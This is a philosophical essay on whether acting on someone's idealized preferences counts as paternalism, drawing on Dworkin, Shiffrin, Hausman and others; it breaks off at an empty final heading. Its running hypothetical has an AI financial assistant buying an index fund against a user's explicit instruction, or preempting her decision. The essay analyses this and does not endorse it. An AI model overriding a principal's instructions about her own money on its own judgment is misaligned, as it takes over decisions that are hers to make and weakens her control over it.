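# Non-coercive paternalism: when acting on someone's idealized preferences replaces their judgment

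## Paternalism, idealized preferences and the case used throughout

Paternalism usually means interfering with a person for that person's own good. Governments practice it when they make motorcyclists wear helmets for their own safety, and doctors practice it when they withhold a grim diagnosis to spare a patient distress. According to the philosopher Kalle Grill's *Paternalism* (2012), when the word came into use in the late nineteenth century, writers mostly applied it to the calculated kindness of kings toward subjects and factory owners toward workers. Philosophers now apply it to benevolent restraint by anyone, regardless of rank. John Stuart Mill made the classic case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859), and most liberals since have held that it is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong.

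Non-coercive paternalism, if it exists, involves no force, threat or ban. It usually takes the form of help. One person acts on another's behalf and leaves every option open, but follows a judgment about what the other ought to want, or would want after more thought, instead of what the other asked for. Philosophers disagree about whether such help counts as paternalism, starting with how to define the term.

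### Three conditions

Much of the debate starts from an analysis by the philosopher Gerald Dworkin. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Dworkin proposes that a person X acts paternalistically toward a person Y, by doing or omitting some act Z, when:

1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X acts without Y's consent;
3. X acts only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare, or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

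Grill's names for these are handy: the interference condition, the consent condition and the benevolence condition.

The benevolence condition concerns X's reasons, so an act that leaves Y worse off can still meet it. It also takes in more than health and money. Someone who acts to further Y's own values, as Y holds them, meets it just as fully as someone who acts on a theory of what is good for everybody. Dworkin wonders whether the word "only" is too strong, since people and legislatures often have several reasons at once. (A ban on drunk driving protects drunk drivers, but it protects everyone else on the road too.)

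The consent condition holds whenever Y has not agreed, even if Y has not refused either, as when Y has no idea what is going on. Grill discusses two substitutes that people often offer for consent. Hypothetical consent is what a person would have agreed to, and subsequent consent is approval the person expresses after the event. Either can be good evidence of what someone values, but on Grill's account neither is consent in the strict sense. Actual consent can be very broad. For example, someone who hires a professional to run their finances agrees in advance to many decisions, and can normally withdraw that agreement at any time.

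Most of the difficulty lies in the interference condition, which Dworkin calls "the trickiest to capture." Threats, lies and compulsory requirements clearly meet it, but Dworkin raises two cases that he leaves unsettled. In one, a father doubts that one of his children can manage money, so he leaves that child nothing directly and gives the money to a sibling, with instructions to use it in the first child's interest. The first child never had a legal claim on the inheritance, so it is hard to say what liberty the father has interfered with. In the other, a wife hides her own sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal.

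The condition has also shifted over time. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare quote an earlier, rougher definition of Dworkin's, which refers to "the person being coerced," and raise the question of whether all paternalism involves coercion. A doctor who gives an unconscious patient a blood transfusion that the patient's religion forbids coerces nobody. Grill finds two accounts of interference in the literature. In the first, X restricts Y's choice by removing options. In the second, X substitutes their own judgment or agency for Y's, deciding or acting in Y's place. The first account does not easily cover the transfusion, because the unconscious patient was not choosing anything. The second has trouble with a law that removes one marginal option and leaves people to decide among the rest. Both also depend on a prior account of which matters are Y's to control, since nobody interferes with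 Y by deciding something that was never Y's business. Grill considers this problem largely unsolved.

Other philosophers characterize paternalism differently. Seana Shiffrin focuses on taking over decisions that are another person's to make, while Jonathan Quong focuses on acting on a low estimate of someone's ability.

### Choices, actual preferences and idealized preferences

"What she wants" can refer to a person's choice, her actual preference or her idealized preference. In an example from Grill's *Respect for what?*, a vegetarian in a cafeteria line picks up a beef wrap by mistake. Her choice, the thing she actually does, is the beef wrap. Her actual preference is for the hummus wrap, which she ranks highest all things considered. Suppose also that the hummus has gone bad, and that she would rather have the cheese roll if she knew. The cheese roll is then her idealized preference, the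 one she would have under improved conditions such as full information, consistency and reflection.

So a helpful colleague could choose any of three different lunches for her and claim to be giving her what she wants. Her case isn't unusual, since, as Grill points out, false beliefs, weakness of will and rankings that change with how the options appear are part of ordinary life.

A person's actual preferences include those based on bad information and those she isn't currently thinking about. The vegetarian, for example, prefers not to get food poisoning even while she is thinking about something else. Grill's "true preferences" are the actual preferences that are informed and coherent, though they are easy to confuse with idealized preferences. They could include the vegetarian's wish to avoid food poisoning, but not a preference for the cheese roll over this particular hummus wrap, because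 she does not have that preference yet.

Idealization comes in degrees. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) describes a man, Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, and Fred would ask for that box as soon as someone told him so. Yudkowsky calls this a short distance between the real Fred and the idealized one. At a medium distance, Fred would need long education and argument before he agreed, and at a long distance he would find his own supposed wishes incomprehensible. "What Fred would want" can describe all three cases, but the evidence for it gets weaker as the distance grows.

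Some proposals would have AI systems act on idealized preferences. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humankind would wish if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. In the same essay, he warns against people doing this to each other in everyday life. He writes that a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's will past the point where the friend would readily agree, and that if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's answer is final. He thinks different precautions apply to an AI.

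Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences revealed by the person's behavior, the person's informed preferences, the person's interests, or a set of moral values. A system aligned with informed preferences does "what I would want it to do if I were rational and informed." This option is attractive because people choose badly out of ignorance or addiction, and people who have had little may have learned to ask for little. A system that copied their behavior would reproduce these problems. But someone has to design the filter that turns observed preferences into informed ones, since it cannot be derived from observation alone, and even a fully informed person can want something self-destructive. Gabriel argues instead for fair principles that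 people with different moral beliefs could endorse.

More recent proposals give users more say in the decision. In *Liberal AI*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) favors AI "choice engines" that help consumers overcome missing information and behavioral biases while leaving them free to choose. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to support human flourishing but see a risk of paternalism. They therefore distinguish "consented guidance," in which users authorize a system to align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition," in which someone else defines or enforces those goals.

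### Dana and the bakery

Suppose Dana has an AI assistant that manages her money. She tells it to put £10,000 into her brother's bakery. The assistant predicts that a fully informed and reflective Dana would prefer an index fund, which spreads money across all the companies in a stock-market index. Dana chooses and actually prefers the bakery, but if the prediction is right, her idealized preference is for the fund.

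Some things stay fixed. Dana is a competent adult, the money is hers, and her brother has no claim on it. The assistant's developer earns nothing from either purchase, and the assistant acts only to serve Dana. The forecast is a reasonable one, but it is still a forecast. What varies is what the assistant does with it:

- Variant A: the assistant warns Dana that she would probably prefer the fund if she looked into it, then does as she told it and buys the bakery stake.
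- Variant B: it buys the fund instead. It tells her at once, and she can reverse the purchase free of charge.
- Variant C: Dana gave no instruction about the £10,000. The assistant acts on its forecast and buys the fund.
- Variant D: it buys the bakery stake, but only because her instruction tipped its estimate of what she would prefer on reflection.
- Variant E: it buys the fund despite her instruction, but she had earlier authorized it to act on its estimate of what she would prefer on reflection.

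In Variant D, suppose the assistant starts out 60 percent confident that a reflective Dana would prefer the fund. Dana then asks for the bakery, which suggests that she may know something about the business or care more about her brother's venture than the assistant could tell from her records. The assistant's confidence in the fund drops to 45 percent, so it buys the bakery stake. If its confidence had started at 80 percent and dropped to 65, it would have chosen the fund despite the same request.

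A and D therefore put the same investment in Dana's account, but only in A does her instruction settle the matter once the warning is over. In D it counts as evidence that could have been outweighed.

B bears on the interference condition. Dana only has to ask again to get her bakery stake, so it is not obvious which option the assistant has taken from her. She may even be grateful, though in Grill's terms that would be subsequent consent, which is not strictly consent. In C there is no instruction for the assistant to override, and Dana has neither agreed nor refused, so everything depends on what she would have said.

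In E, the consent condition is the one in doubt. Dana's arrangement resembles hiring a financial manager, and it looks like the consented guidance that Laukkonen and colleagues describe. But clients can normally withdraw such permission whenever they like, and Dana may have withdrawn hers by telling the assistant to buy into the bakery. Grill discusses the opposite arrangement, in which Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them in advance to ignore his later pleas. Whether Dana's authorization is more like a client's or more like Odysseus's depends on what she meant by it.

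Dana's case is realistic. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults on 45 scenarios in which an AI agent might act for them. Respondents were more willing to automate a task when they expected it to save them money. In their written answers, they tended to favor letting the AI do much of the work while people kept oversight, approval or the final decision. Dana has handed over the work in all five variants, but it is harder to say how much of the final decision she has kept.

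### Whether an act is paternalistic and whether it is wrong

Whether the assistant acts paternalistically is a separate question from whether it acts wrongly. Many people regard seat-belt laws as paternalistic and still support them. And if the assistant had bought the fund because its developer earned a commission on the sale, it would have wronged Dana without being paternalistic, since nobody would have been acting for her good.

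Jessica Begon, in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, observes that few philosophers are simply for or against paternalism, and that much of the current argument is over how to define it and why it might be wrong. Dworkin prefers to start with a morally neutral definition and turn to a moral one only if that fails. Grill's encyclopedia article describes the drawbacks of each approach. With a neutral definition, people can agree that an act is paternalistic while they argue about whether anyone should do it, but the definition will probably include some acts that nobody minds and exclude others that people resent for the same reasons they resent paternalism. A definition based on that resentment avoids the mismatch, but then calling variant B paternalistic already implies that something counts against it.

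Dworkin suggests that the ordinary word "paternalism" may be too vague for careful work, and that one analysis might suit doctors and patients while another suits a state considering a ban on unhealthy food. Dana's assistant looks more like the doctor than the state, because it deals with one person whose affairs it knows well. But it differs from both because its whole job is to carry out what she wants.

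## The view that paternalism requires interference with liberty

The liberty view treats Dworkin's interference condition as essential, so an act that interferes with neither someone's liberty nor their autonomy isn't paternalistic, however kindly meant. Daniel Hausman (2018), in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, notes that until the last couple of decades philosophers treated coercion, or some limit on freedom, as part of what the word meant. If they were right, Dana's assistant can defend buying her a fund that she can swap for the bakery stake at no charge, because the purchase leaves her as free as she was before.

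### Why liberty seems to be the right test

Mill's principle forbids society to force an adult to do something merely because it would be better for him. Dworkin's early essay on paternalism starts from that principle and contains his rougher definition, in terms of coercion. His examples include compulsory saving for retirement and bans on gambling. He also lists rules that carry no penalty, such as the courts' refusal to uphold a contract in which someone sells himself into servitude, so even this early definition covers more than force and threats.

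Hausman doubts that Mill can settle the definition of paternalism. The word didn't exist when Mill wrote *On Liberty*, and Mill objected to coercion whether or not it was well meant. He said little about posted warnings because they coerce nobody, so we can't infer from this whether he would have called them paternalistic.

Ordinary usage gives the view better support. In one passage, the economist Richard Thaler counts it as paternalism to give accurate directions to someone who asks the way to the subway. Hausman objects that if this is paternalism, it is a mystery why anyone has qualms about paternalism. The liberty view avoids this problem because giving directions does not interfere with anyone's liberty, and so is not paternalism. Gifts and advice also fall outside the definition, at least when the recipient can turn them down.

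Refusals of help are more contentious. In Hausman's example, a student, Martha, won't help Mary with a math problem because she thinks Mary should work it out for herself. Hausman counts this as paternalism. On the liberty view, it isn't, because Mary can still solve the problem, ask someone else or give up, and she had no claim on Martha's time. That seems sensible for homework. It is harder to accept in Hausman's example of politicians who would cut unemployment insurance because they think it harms the unemployed by discouraging work. The cut forbids nobody to do anything, but it looks a lot like a government deciding what is good for people.

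Another attraction of the liberty view is that it relies less on motives, which are hard to establish. Dworkin's early essay mentions a helmet law that legislators may have passed purely to protect motorcyclists. The Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld such a law partly because injured riders might end up living at public expense. Similarly, Dana can see from her account what the assistant bought, but she would find it harder to learn how it assessed her judgment.

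This advantage is only partial, because the benevolence condition still depends on why someone acted. An observer can tell that an act is not paternalistic if it does not interfere with liberty, but must know the reason for an interference to classify it as paternalistic. This is harder when the reasons are mixed, and Hausman mentions one possible test, which is whether the policy-maker would have gone ahead from benevolence alone.

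The liberty view also explains why well-meaning people should have to justify their actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, the intention to do good might seem to put the burden of proof on whoever objects, but interference puts it on the person who interferes. Anyone who drops the interference condition needs another account of what the paternalist must justify.

### The sleeping pills and the bequest

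Whether the wife who hides her sleeping pills interferes with her husband's liberty depends on what liberty is. If it consists of whatever he is physically able to do, she has reduced it, because he can no longer reach the pills. But then locking up your own whisky before an alcoholic friend visits also interferes with the friend's liberty, as do many other ordinary acts of consideration. If liberty covers only what he has a right to do, she hasn't reduced it, because the pills are hers. Her act then isn't paternalistic if paternalism requires interference with liberty, although it closely resembles the textbook examples.

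If the pills had been his, both readings would have given the same answer. The case also changes if she fills the bottle with cough medicine instead of hiding the pills. Her husband can still drink from the bottle, but she has deceived him about what is inside. Dworkin discusses the same trick, but with the husband deceiving his wife.

Dworkin lists lying among the clear cases of interference, yet he has trouble saying what a lie interferes with. A threat attaches a penalty to an option, whereas many lies add no penalty but make the option harder to take in a way the victim can't see. A doctor who falsely tells a patient that he isn't dying may be trying to protect the patient's mood rather than influence any particular choice. Dworkin considers whether such lies affect liberty, autonomy, the voluntariness of what people do, or just their ability to achieve their aims, and leaves the question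 open. Including the words "or autonomy" lets the liberty view count lies as paternalistic, but the test then requires more than checking which options remain.

The bequest is harder for the liberty view to explain. The child whose share went to a sibling for safekeeping had no legal claim to it, so Dworkin finds no loss of liberty or, on most conceptions, of autonomy. If the father had left everything to a museum, the child would have been worse off, but nobody would have called it paternalism. Leaving the share to a sibling gives the child a grievance that the museum bequest would not have, because the father decided that this child couldn't be trusted with money.

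Defenders of the liberty view can admit the grievance without calling it paternalism. They can say that the father was condescending, but the money was his, and people may give their money away for insulting reasons. This is a respectable answer, but it puts a father who withholds money because his child would waste it in a different category from a state that compels saving because citizens would waste their wages, even though both act for much the same reason. The two cases differ only in who owned the money, and in Dana's case the money was hers.

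### Gert and Culver's alternative

In *Paternalistic Behavior* (1976), Bernard Gert, a philosopher, and Charles Culver, a psychiatrist, argued that paternalism need not limit anyone's liberty but does involve breaking a moral rule toward a person for that person's own good. Moral rules forbid depriving people of freedom, but also deceiving them, causing them pain and breaking promises to them.

Under their full definition, a paternalist believes that his act is for another person's good and that he is qualified to act on her behalf. He believes that the act breaks a moral rule, or will require him to break one later, and that her good justifies it regardless of her consent. He also believes that she thinks she generally knows what is good for her. This last condition means that nobody can be paternalistic toward a newborn baby.

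Lies are now easy to classify, because deception breaks a rule whether or not it closes off an option. The unconscious patient whose religion forbids transfusions also fits, because when he wakes up, the doctor will have to either conceal what happened or distress him by revealing it. The wife breaks no rule by putting her own pills in a drawer, but she does if she lies about where they are.

Gert and Culver's test gives the same result as the liberty view in the bequest case. The father has broken no moral rule unless he had promised the child the money, and Martha hasn't broken one either. The test recognizes more ways of wronging someone than the liberty view does, but it still requires a breach that can be described without mentioning a low opinion of the person. It also gives up moral neutrality, since nobody can apply it without first deciding what the moral rules are. The liberty view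 has the same problem if it defines liberty by what people have a right to do.

### Whether nudges are paternalistic

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, reject the liberty view, calling it a misconception that paternalism always involves coercion. They count a policy as paternalistic if it tries to influence people's choices to make them better off. Thaler and Sunstein (2008), in *Nudge*, add that the policy must aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves." They define a nudge as any feature of the way a choice is set up that predictably changes what people do without forbidding an option or altering their financial incentives much, and that is easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, unlike banning junk food.

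Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example is automatic enrollment in retirement plans. When employers enroll workers automatically and let them opt out, many more end up in the plan than when workers have to sign up. Thaler and Sunstein call this paternalistic because the employer is deliberately moving workers toward something better, not just trying to reproduce what they would have chosen anyway.

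They also argue that this kind of paternalism is often unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put the food in some order, and if the order changes what people pick, there may be no prior preference for the director to follow. But this shows only that influence is unavoidable, because by their own definition a paternalist tries to make people better off, and a director who orders the dishes at random isn't trying to do that.

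Dworkin doubts that nudges count as paternalism, because nothing in the definition of a nudge corresponds to his interference condition. A warning on a cigarette pack, for example, does not interfere with any smoker's liberty or autonomy. He suggests that "benevolence" would serve as well, though he allows that a broader definition of paternalism might be useful for some purposes. He also quotes Riccardo Rebonato, who describes libertarian paternalists as exploiting people's biases to steer them, reversibly, toward the choices they would make under idealized conditions. This description comes close to Dana's case.

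Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch took a middle position in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), which Collins quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018). They distinguish freedom, the alternatives a person can choose, from autonomy, her control over her own evaluation and deliberation. An employer who sets up a voluntary retirement plan gives workers a new alternative. If the employer designs the plan around their known weaknesses so that they save more, this leaves their freedom almost untouched but takes away some of their control. Hausman and Welch see something paternalistic in designing the plan this way, beyond mere kindness.

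In Hausman and Welch's strongest example, which is imaginary, subliminal messages work and the government flashes "Brush your teeth!" during popular television programs. A driver who buckles up to avoid a fine still chooses, though from fewer options. A viewer who brushes his teeth because of the message doesn't know why he is doing it. Hausman and Welch think the message could be a greater threat to liberty, broadly conceived, than the fine.

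They don't condemn every nudge. They accept that shaping people's choices must be permissible where it can't be avoided. A cooling-off period may help people choose rationally, because it counteracts hasty decisions without pushing them toward any particular one. But they think it matters whether somebody shaped a choice on purpose, because calculated shaping imposes one person's will on another, even when the person being influenced would have chosen just as badly without it.

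The liberty view can accommodate much of this by appealing to "autonomy", so that a hidden message counts as paternalistic but an honest warning does not. But Hausman and Welch also say that the nudger aims to replace the other person's judgment with his own. This is a different complaint, because it would apply even to someone who acted openly and exploited no bias. Hausman's 2018 definition of paternalist policy depends entirely on this aim. Adapting an account of Shiffrin's, he asks whether policy-makers aim, for a person's benefit, to put their own decision in place of one that properly belongs to that person. Restricting liberty is one way to do so. He still used the phrase "paternalistic nudges" in the title of *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022).

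### Dana's money

In Variant A, the assistant warns Dana and then buys the bakery stake. By Sunstein and Thaler's definition, the warning is paternalistic because the assistant is trying to influence her choice for her benefit. Dworkin, like Hausman and Welch, has no reason to agree if the warning is honest and gives her reasons. This difference favors the liberty view, because it would be strange to use the same word for telling Dana about a risk and for disregarding her answer.

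In Variant B, the assistant buys the fund against her instruction. Suppose that when she hears of it, prices haven't moved and her brother still wants the money. If we measure her liberty by the options open to her, she has lost almost none of it, since she can still get the bakery stake by sending one message. The purchase might therefore seem like a nudge.

But automatic enrollment applies to workers who haven't said what they want. The assistant is more like an employer who enrolls a worker after she has submitted a form declining to join. And the evidence on defaults suggests that being able to reverse the choice for free matters less than it seems, because people tend to leave things as they find them. Dana had already done everything she needed to do to get the bakery stake, but now she will own the fund unless she reverses the assistant's choice.

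A better objection to B on the liberty view is that the £10,000 belongs to Dana. A neighbor who takes a car without asking has still taken it, even if he returns it washed and with a full tank. If a person's liberty includes directing the use of her own property, the assistant interfered with it by placing the order, and a refund doesn't change that. Gert and Culver's test probably gives the same result, since an assistant that undertakes to carry out Dana's instructions and then disregards one has broken its word. So B is paternalistic on the liberty view, but only if liberty means more than the number of options left open. Applying the view requires knowing whose money it is and what the assistant had permission to do with it.

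In Variant C, Dana gave no instruction about the £10,000. If the assistant had no authority to invest it, C is another case of someone using her property without permission. But if her original arrangement lets the assistant invest spare cash at its discretion, buying the fund breaks no rule, overrides no instruction, takes nothing from her that she hadn't already handed over, and doesn't exploit a bias. On the liberty view, the purchase then isn't paternalistic. That seems right in most circumstances, as it would for a human financial manager.

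Suppose the assistant knows that Dana plans to decide about the bakery on Saturday, and it buys the fund on Friday because it expects her to decide badly. It has the same authority and places the same order as before, and she can reverse it just as easily. Dana could reasonably object to the Friday purchase even if she would have been happy with the ordinary one. A defender of the liberty view can say that the assistant, like the father, was condescending but took nothing from her. That reply is less convincing here than it was about the bequest, because the father was deciding what to do with his own money, while the assistant bought the fund to preempt a decision that was Dana's to make.

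## Shiffrin: taking over what is another person's to decide

The Friday purchase is paternalistic on Seana Shiffrin's account, even though it takes nothing from Dana. Shiffrin, a philosopher who also teaches law, developed the account in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000), an article about contracts.

Under the unconscionability doctrine, courts can refuse to enforce a contract whose terms are grossly unfair. Suppose a store sells furniture on credit to a customer with little money, and the small print lets the store repossess everything she has ever bought there if she misses one payment. She misses one, and the store asks a court to order the goods returned. If the court refuses, critics accuse it of paternalism, because the customer is an adult who signed the contract, and the court seems to be telling her that she may not make bargains that are bad for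 her.

### Why a court may refuse

Shiffrin replies that the court need not be motivated by the customer's good. The store is asking public officials to collect the furniture, not just to leave its bargain alone, and judges, like other people, may generally refuse to help with something wrong. A locksmith can refuse to change the locks for a landlord evicting a family without having an opinion on whether the family should have signed the lease. Similarly, a court can refuse to assist in exploitation without deciding whether the customer chose well.

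Two judges could therefore refuse to enforce the same credit agreement for different reasons. One thinks that customers like this can't be trusted with a credit agreement. The other thinks the customer was shrewd and took the only credit on offer, but won't help the store collect. Both refusals affect the customer's options in the same way. For Shiffrin, only the first judge is paternalistic, so she needs a definition that depends on the judge's motive rather than on what happens to anyone's liberty.

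### The definition

Cornell, in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (2015), quotes Shiffrin's definition in full. A behaves paternalistically toward B, by doing something or by failing to do it, when A's behavior:

1. aims to affect B or B's "sphere of legitimate agency," or aims to avoid affecting them (the aim clause);
2. substitutes A's judgment or agency for B's (the substitution clause);
3. concerns B's own interests, or other matters legitimately under B's control (the subject clause);
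4. rests on A's view that A's judgment or agency in those matters is, or probably is, in some respect better than B's (the superiority clause).

A person's sphere of legitimate agency consists of the matters that are properly theirs to decide or carry out. Dana's sphere includes her savings but not her brother's recipes.

"Judgment or agency" covers two ways of taking over. Someone replaces your judgment by choosing for you, and replaces your agency by accepting your choice but carrying it out for you because you would botch it. Begon gives the example of someone who takes and hides a smoker's cigarettes without permission, although the smoker has agreed that she wants to quit. Both think quitting is good for her, and the person hiding the cigarettes doubts only her willpower.

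The belief required by the superiority clause can be limited to one subject, such as money, and A need not be very good at that subject. Cholbi (2016) makes both points in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, which defends a view close to Shiffrin's. A person of ordinary financial competence can be paternalistic toward a novice, and an expert can be paternalistic toward both. A also need not see B as a child. Cholbi thinks the philosopher Peter de Marneffe exaggerates Shiffrin's account on this point.

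### What the definition covers

Begon recounts one of Shiffrin's examples, in which someone refuses to help a friend build shelves because the friend would benefit from learning carpentry and won't learn without a push. The refusal is paternalistic, though it coerces nobody. It would not be paternalistic if the person refused because of a bad back. Hausman's example of Martha, the student who won't help with the math problem, is much the same.

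Adding options can be paternalistic too. Suppose someone asks her friends not to offer her wine because she finds it hard to say no, and they offer it anyway because they think resisting will build her character. She has more choices than she asked for, but they have overruled her decision about how to manage temptation.

Cholbi argues that an omission, such as withholding information for someone's benefit, can be paternalistic even though it leaves that person's thinking unchanged. The person withholding it has predicted what the other would do with and without the information, and has chosen the result that seems better. Cholbi sees no reason to treat this differently from intervening to change the result. Offers can also be paternalistic, as when A bribes B to do something because A thinks B's judgment is too poor for B to do it for its own sake.

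The definition also covers the father's bequest, because he had the sibling manage it instead of the child, for the child's sake. This is true even though the child had no legal claim to it.

Shiffrin's most controversial departure is to drop the benevolence condition. She imagines a park ranger who stops a climber from trying a dangerous route because an accident would break the climber's spouse's heart. She also imagines a conference attendee who, believing they can phrase it better, interrupts another person's question and asks it for them. The ranger is acting for the spouse, and the interrupter may not be acting for anyone's welfare. Shiffrin counts both as paternalistic because each takes over something that was the other person's to do.

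Begon reports that few philosophers share these intuitions. The interrupter is rude in a way that resembles paternalism, but we could just call them "presumptuous". The argument for Shiffrin's usage is that the person interrupted has the same complaint as someone whose friend orders for them in a restaurant. Dana's case doesn't depend on whether Shiffrin's usage is right, because her assistant acts for her good in every variant.

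### Giving reasons

Persuasion usually isn't paternalistic on Shiffrin's account, because the listener still weighs the reasons and decides. This holds even if the speaker is sure of knowing better, which satisfies the superiority clause. In the passage that Cholbi starts from, Mill similarly allows reasoning with people, persuading them and entreating them where he forbids compelling them.

George Tsai argued in 2014 that there are exceptions. According to the summary in the Diversity Reading List, a catalogue of philosophy readings, they arise when a person offers reasons out of distrust of the other's agency, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a matter within the other's sphere. Timing can matter a great deal because, as Begon explains Tsai's argument, reasons can arrive so early that they preempt the other person's deliberation. Imagine a father who hears that his adult daughter has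 two job offers and sends her a full comparison that evening, with a recommendation, before she has had a chance to think. Even if everything in it is accurate, he has done the deliberating that she was about to do.

Philosophers who accept that such persuasion can be wrong disagree about why. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* argues that the wrong lies in acting against the person's will. On that view, the daughter's complaint would depend on whether she wanted her father's help, and even well-timed advice could wrong her if she had asked him to stay out of it. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry for the sake of what they will come to believe or understand. The daughter then has a complaint about her father's interference with how she forms her opinion,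 even if the choice of job remains hers.

### Motives and justifications

De Marneffe's main objection, as Grill (2015) reports it in *Antipaternalism as a Filter on Reasons*, concerns Shiffrin's argument about contracts. Shiffrin defines paternalism by motive, yet she defends the unconscionability doctrine by offering a justification for it, which may differ from the motive for adopting it. Courts might have adopted the doctrine to protect poor customers from themselves, even though the best argument for it is that courts shouldn't assist exploitation. Finding that better argument doesn't change the courts' motive, so on Shiffrin's own definition they would still have acted paternalistically. Grill adds that if a benevolent motive is as insulting as Shiffrin thinks, it is hard to see how a good justification that motivated nobody could remove the insult.

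Shiffrin can concede most of this. Her argument shows only that a court can apply the doctrine without paternalism, not that any particular court has done so, but that is enough to answer critics who think the doctrine is inherently paternalistic.

Grill suggests another way to make Shiffrin's position consistent. Instead of sorting acts into paternalistic and nonpaternalistic ones, we could say that certain facts must not count as reasons. The wish to avoid complicity would then count in favor of the doctrine, but the benefit to the weaker party would not. This removes the conflict, but it also means that a judge's actual motive no longer matters unless we add a separate rule about it, and Shiffrin thinks the motive is what makes paternalism insulting.

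De Marneffe's definition, which is for government policies, is much narrower than Shiffrin's. A policy is paternalistic toward a person only if it limits her choices, she would prefer that it didn't, the government has it only because those involved believe or once believed that it would benefit her, and nobody could fully justify it without counting that benefit. Under this definition, the shelves, the climber's spouse and the conference question are not cases of paternalism.

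But this definition has trouble even with ordinary laws. Grill points out that when a law restricts a large group, the benefits to everyone else in the group will usually be enough to motivate and justify it, so under this definition the law is not paternalistic toward any single member. De Marneffe also describes a case that challenges the requirement that choices be limited. A government offers gay people free psychotherapy to change their sexual orientation, purely to make them happier. The offer limits nobody's choices, but Cornell thinks it is plainly paternalistic.

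### Who decides what is in the sphere

A more basic complaint is that Shiffrin's definition presupposes what B is entitled to control, when it should explain this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that a concept isn't purely descriptive if we have to settle a question about someone's rights before applying it. Begon finds no account of the sphere's boundaries in Shiffrin's article.

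Quong argues that Shiffrin's account gives wrong answers. In his example, he refuses to lend someone £50 because he fears that they will spend it on heroin. This looks paternalistic, but the £50 is within Quong's own sphere, so he thinks Shiffrin's account can't classify it that way. Begon replies that the refusal is aimed at what the borrower does with their own body, which is within the borrower's sphere. A simpler reply is that Shiffrin's subject clause covers B's own interests *or* matters under B's control, and a heroin habit concerns the borrower's interests.

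But the shorter answer makes the definition very broad. Grill imagines that you disapprove of friendliness and think I should be less friendly to you. I stay as friendly as ever, without imposing, partly because I hope to draw you out of your isolation. I am acting on my own view of your interests, which I think is better than yours. Grill finds nothing objectionable in this and concludes that substituting one's judgment for another's is a problem only when it leads to a limit on liberty.

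Shiffrin's best reply is that no substitution has taken place, since I decide how friendly to be and you still decide how to respond. That seems right, but it relies on the substitution clause for something the subject clause seemed to settle. It also brings back the question of whose sphere the decision falls in, because we have to know whose decision it was before we can say that anyone's judgment was replaced. The £50 case is then less clear than Begon's reply suggests, because Quong decided about his own money and the borrower can still look for heroin money elsewhere.

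Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights*, tries to supply the missing account. A matter is within a competent adult's sphere if he has a claim right against others taking it over, meaning they have a duty not to. Others can take it over by interfering with his decision, circumventing it, replacing it or ignoring it. To work out what the sphere contains, Sheintul follows Begon in starting from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of the capabilities that a flourishing life requires. The sphere then includes decisions about health, education, play, intimate relationships, religion, politics and property, among others.

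Sheintul tests the account on birthday presents. Amy gives a book to her co-worker Sam, who likes reading. She acts for his good without taking over any decision of his. In a second version, Sam has told her that he dislikes reading and doesn't want a book, and she gives him one anyway because she thinks he is missing out. He can leave it on a shelf, so his options are no worse than before. But it was up to Sam to decide which gifts to accept, and Amy ignored his decision.

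This doesn't remove the circularity. Sheintul explains the sphere by a right against takeover, and is agnostic about whether people have that right. So the account can't tell us whether an act is paternalistic until we know who is entitled to decide what. The liberty view has the same problem. In Dana's case, though, the question of who is entitled to decide is easy, because any plausible list of what is a person's to decide includes how to invest her own savings.

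### Cornell's alternative

Cornell agrees with Shiffrin that paternalism is insulting and that it need not aim at the other person's benefit, but he denies that the insult lies in the motive. He thinks a paternalistic act implies that the actor knows better than the other person about something in that person's control, and that the act is wrong to the extent that expressing this is offensive. He thinks acts, like words, can insult people even when no harm was meant.

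Several of his cases support this. A ranger forbids climbing on some rocks to protect rare lichens, without thinking about the climbers, who have recently had accidents there. A father gives his adult daughter a business suit that he thinks she will enjoy, though she doesn't want to work in an office. Cornell says the climbers and the daughter can reasonably complain of paternalism, and that explaining the innocent motive doesn't necessarily answer the complaint.

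He also argues that someone deciding what to do should not look for motives. A legislator who hears that a helmet law would be paternalistic takes this as a reason to vote against it. She can't assess that reason by guessing her colleagues' motives, since some want to protect riders, some want to save on hospital bills, and some have received donations from helmet manufacturers.

The lichen case is not very convincing. If the ranger never thought of the climbers, they seem to have misread the sign, and an explanation should satisfy them. The suit is a better example, because the father did form a view of what his daughter's life should contain, even if he didn't notice. Cholbi can accommodate cases like this by comparing paternalism to cruelty. We explain cruelty by describing what deliberately cruel people have in mind, but we accept that people can also be cruel by accident or through ignorance.

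Cholbi and Cornell disagree more deeply about whether the intrusion or the insult comes first. For Cholbi, paternalism insults people *because* it intrudes on decisions that are theirs. This seems right about Dana. If the assistant buys the fund, a warm and humble message may remove much of the sting, but she still won't have the bakery stake she asked for. Cornell could answer that the purchase itself implies that Dana doesn't know what to do with her money, however tactful the message. But it implies this only because the decision was hers.

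Cornell's account has the practical advantage that we can apply it to software without asking whether the assistant has an attitude of regarding its own judgment as superior. To apply Shiffrin's account, we need a substitute for that attitude, and the obvious one is the assistant's procedure. If the assistant acts on its own forecast when the forecast conflicts with the instruction, it treats the forecast as the better guide.

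### The five variants

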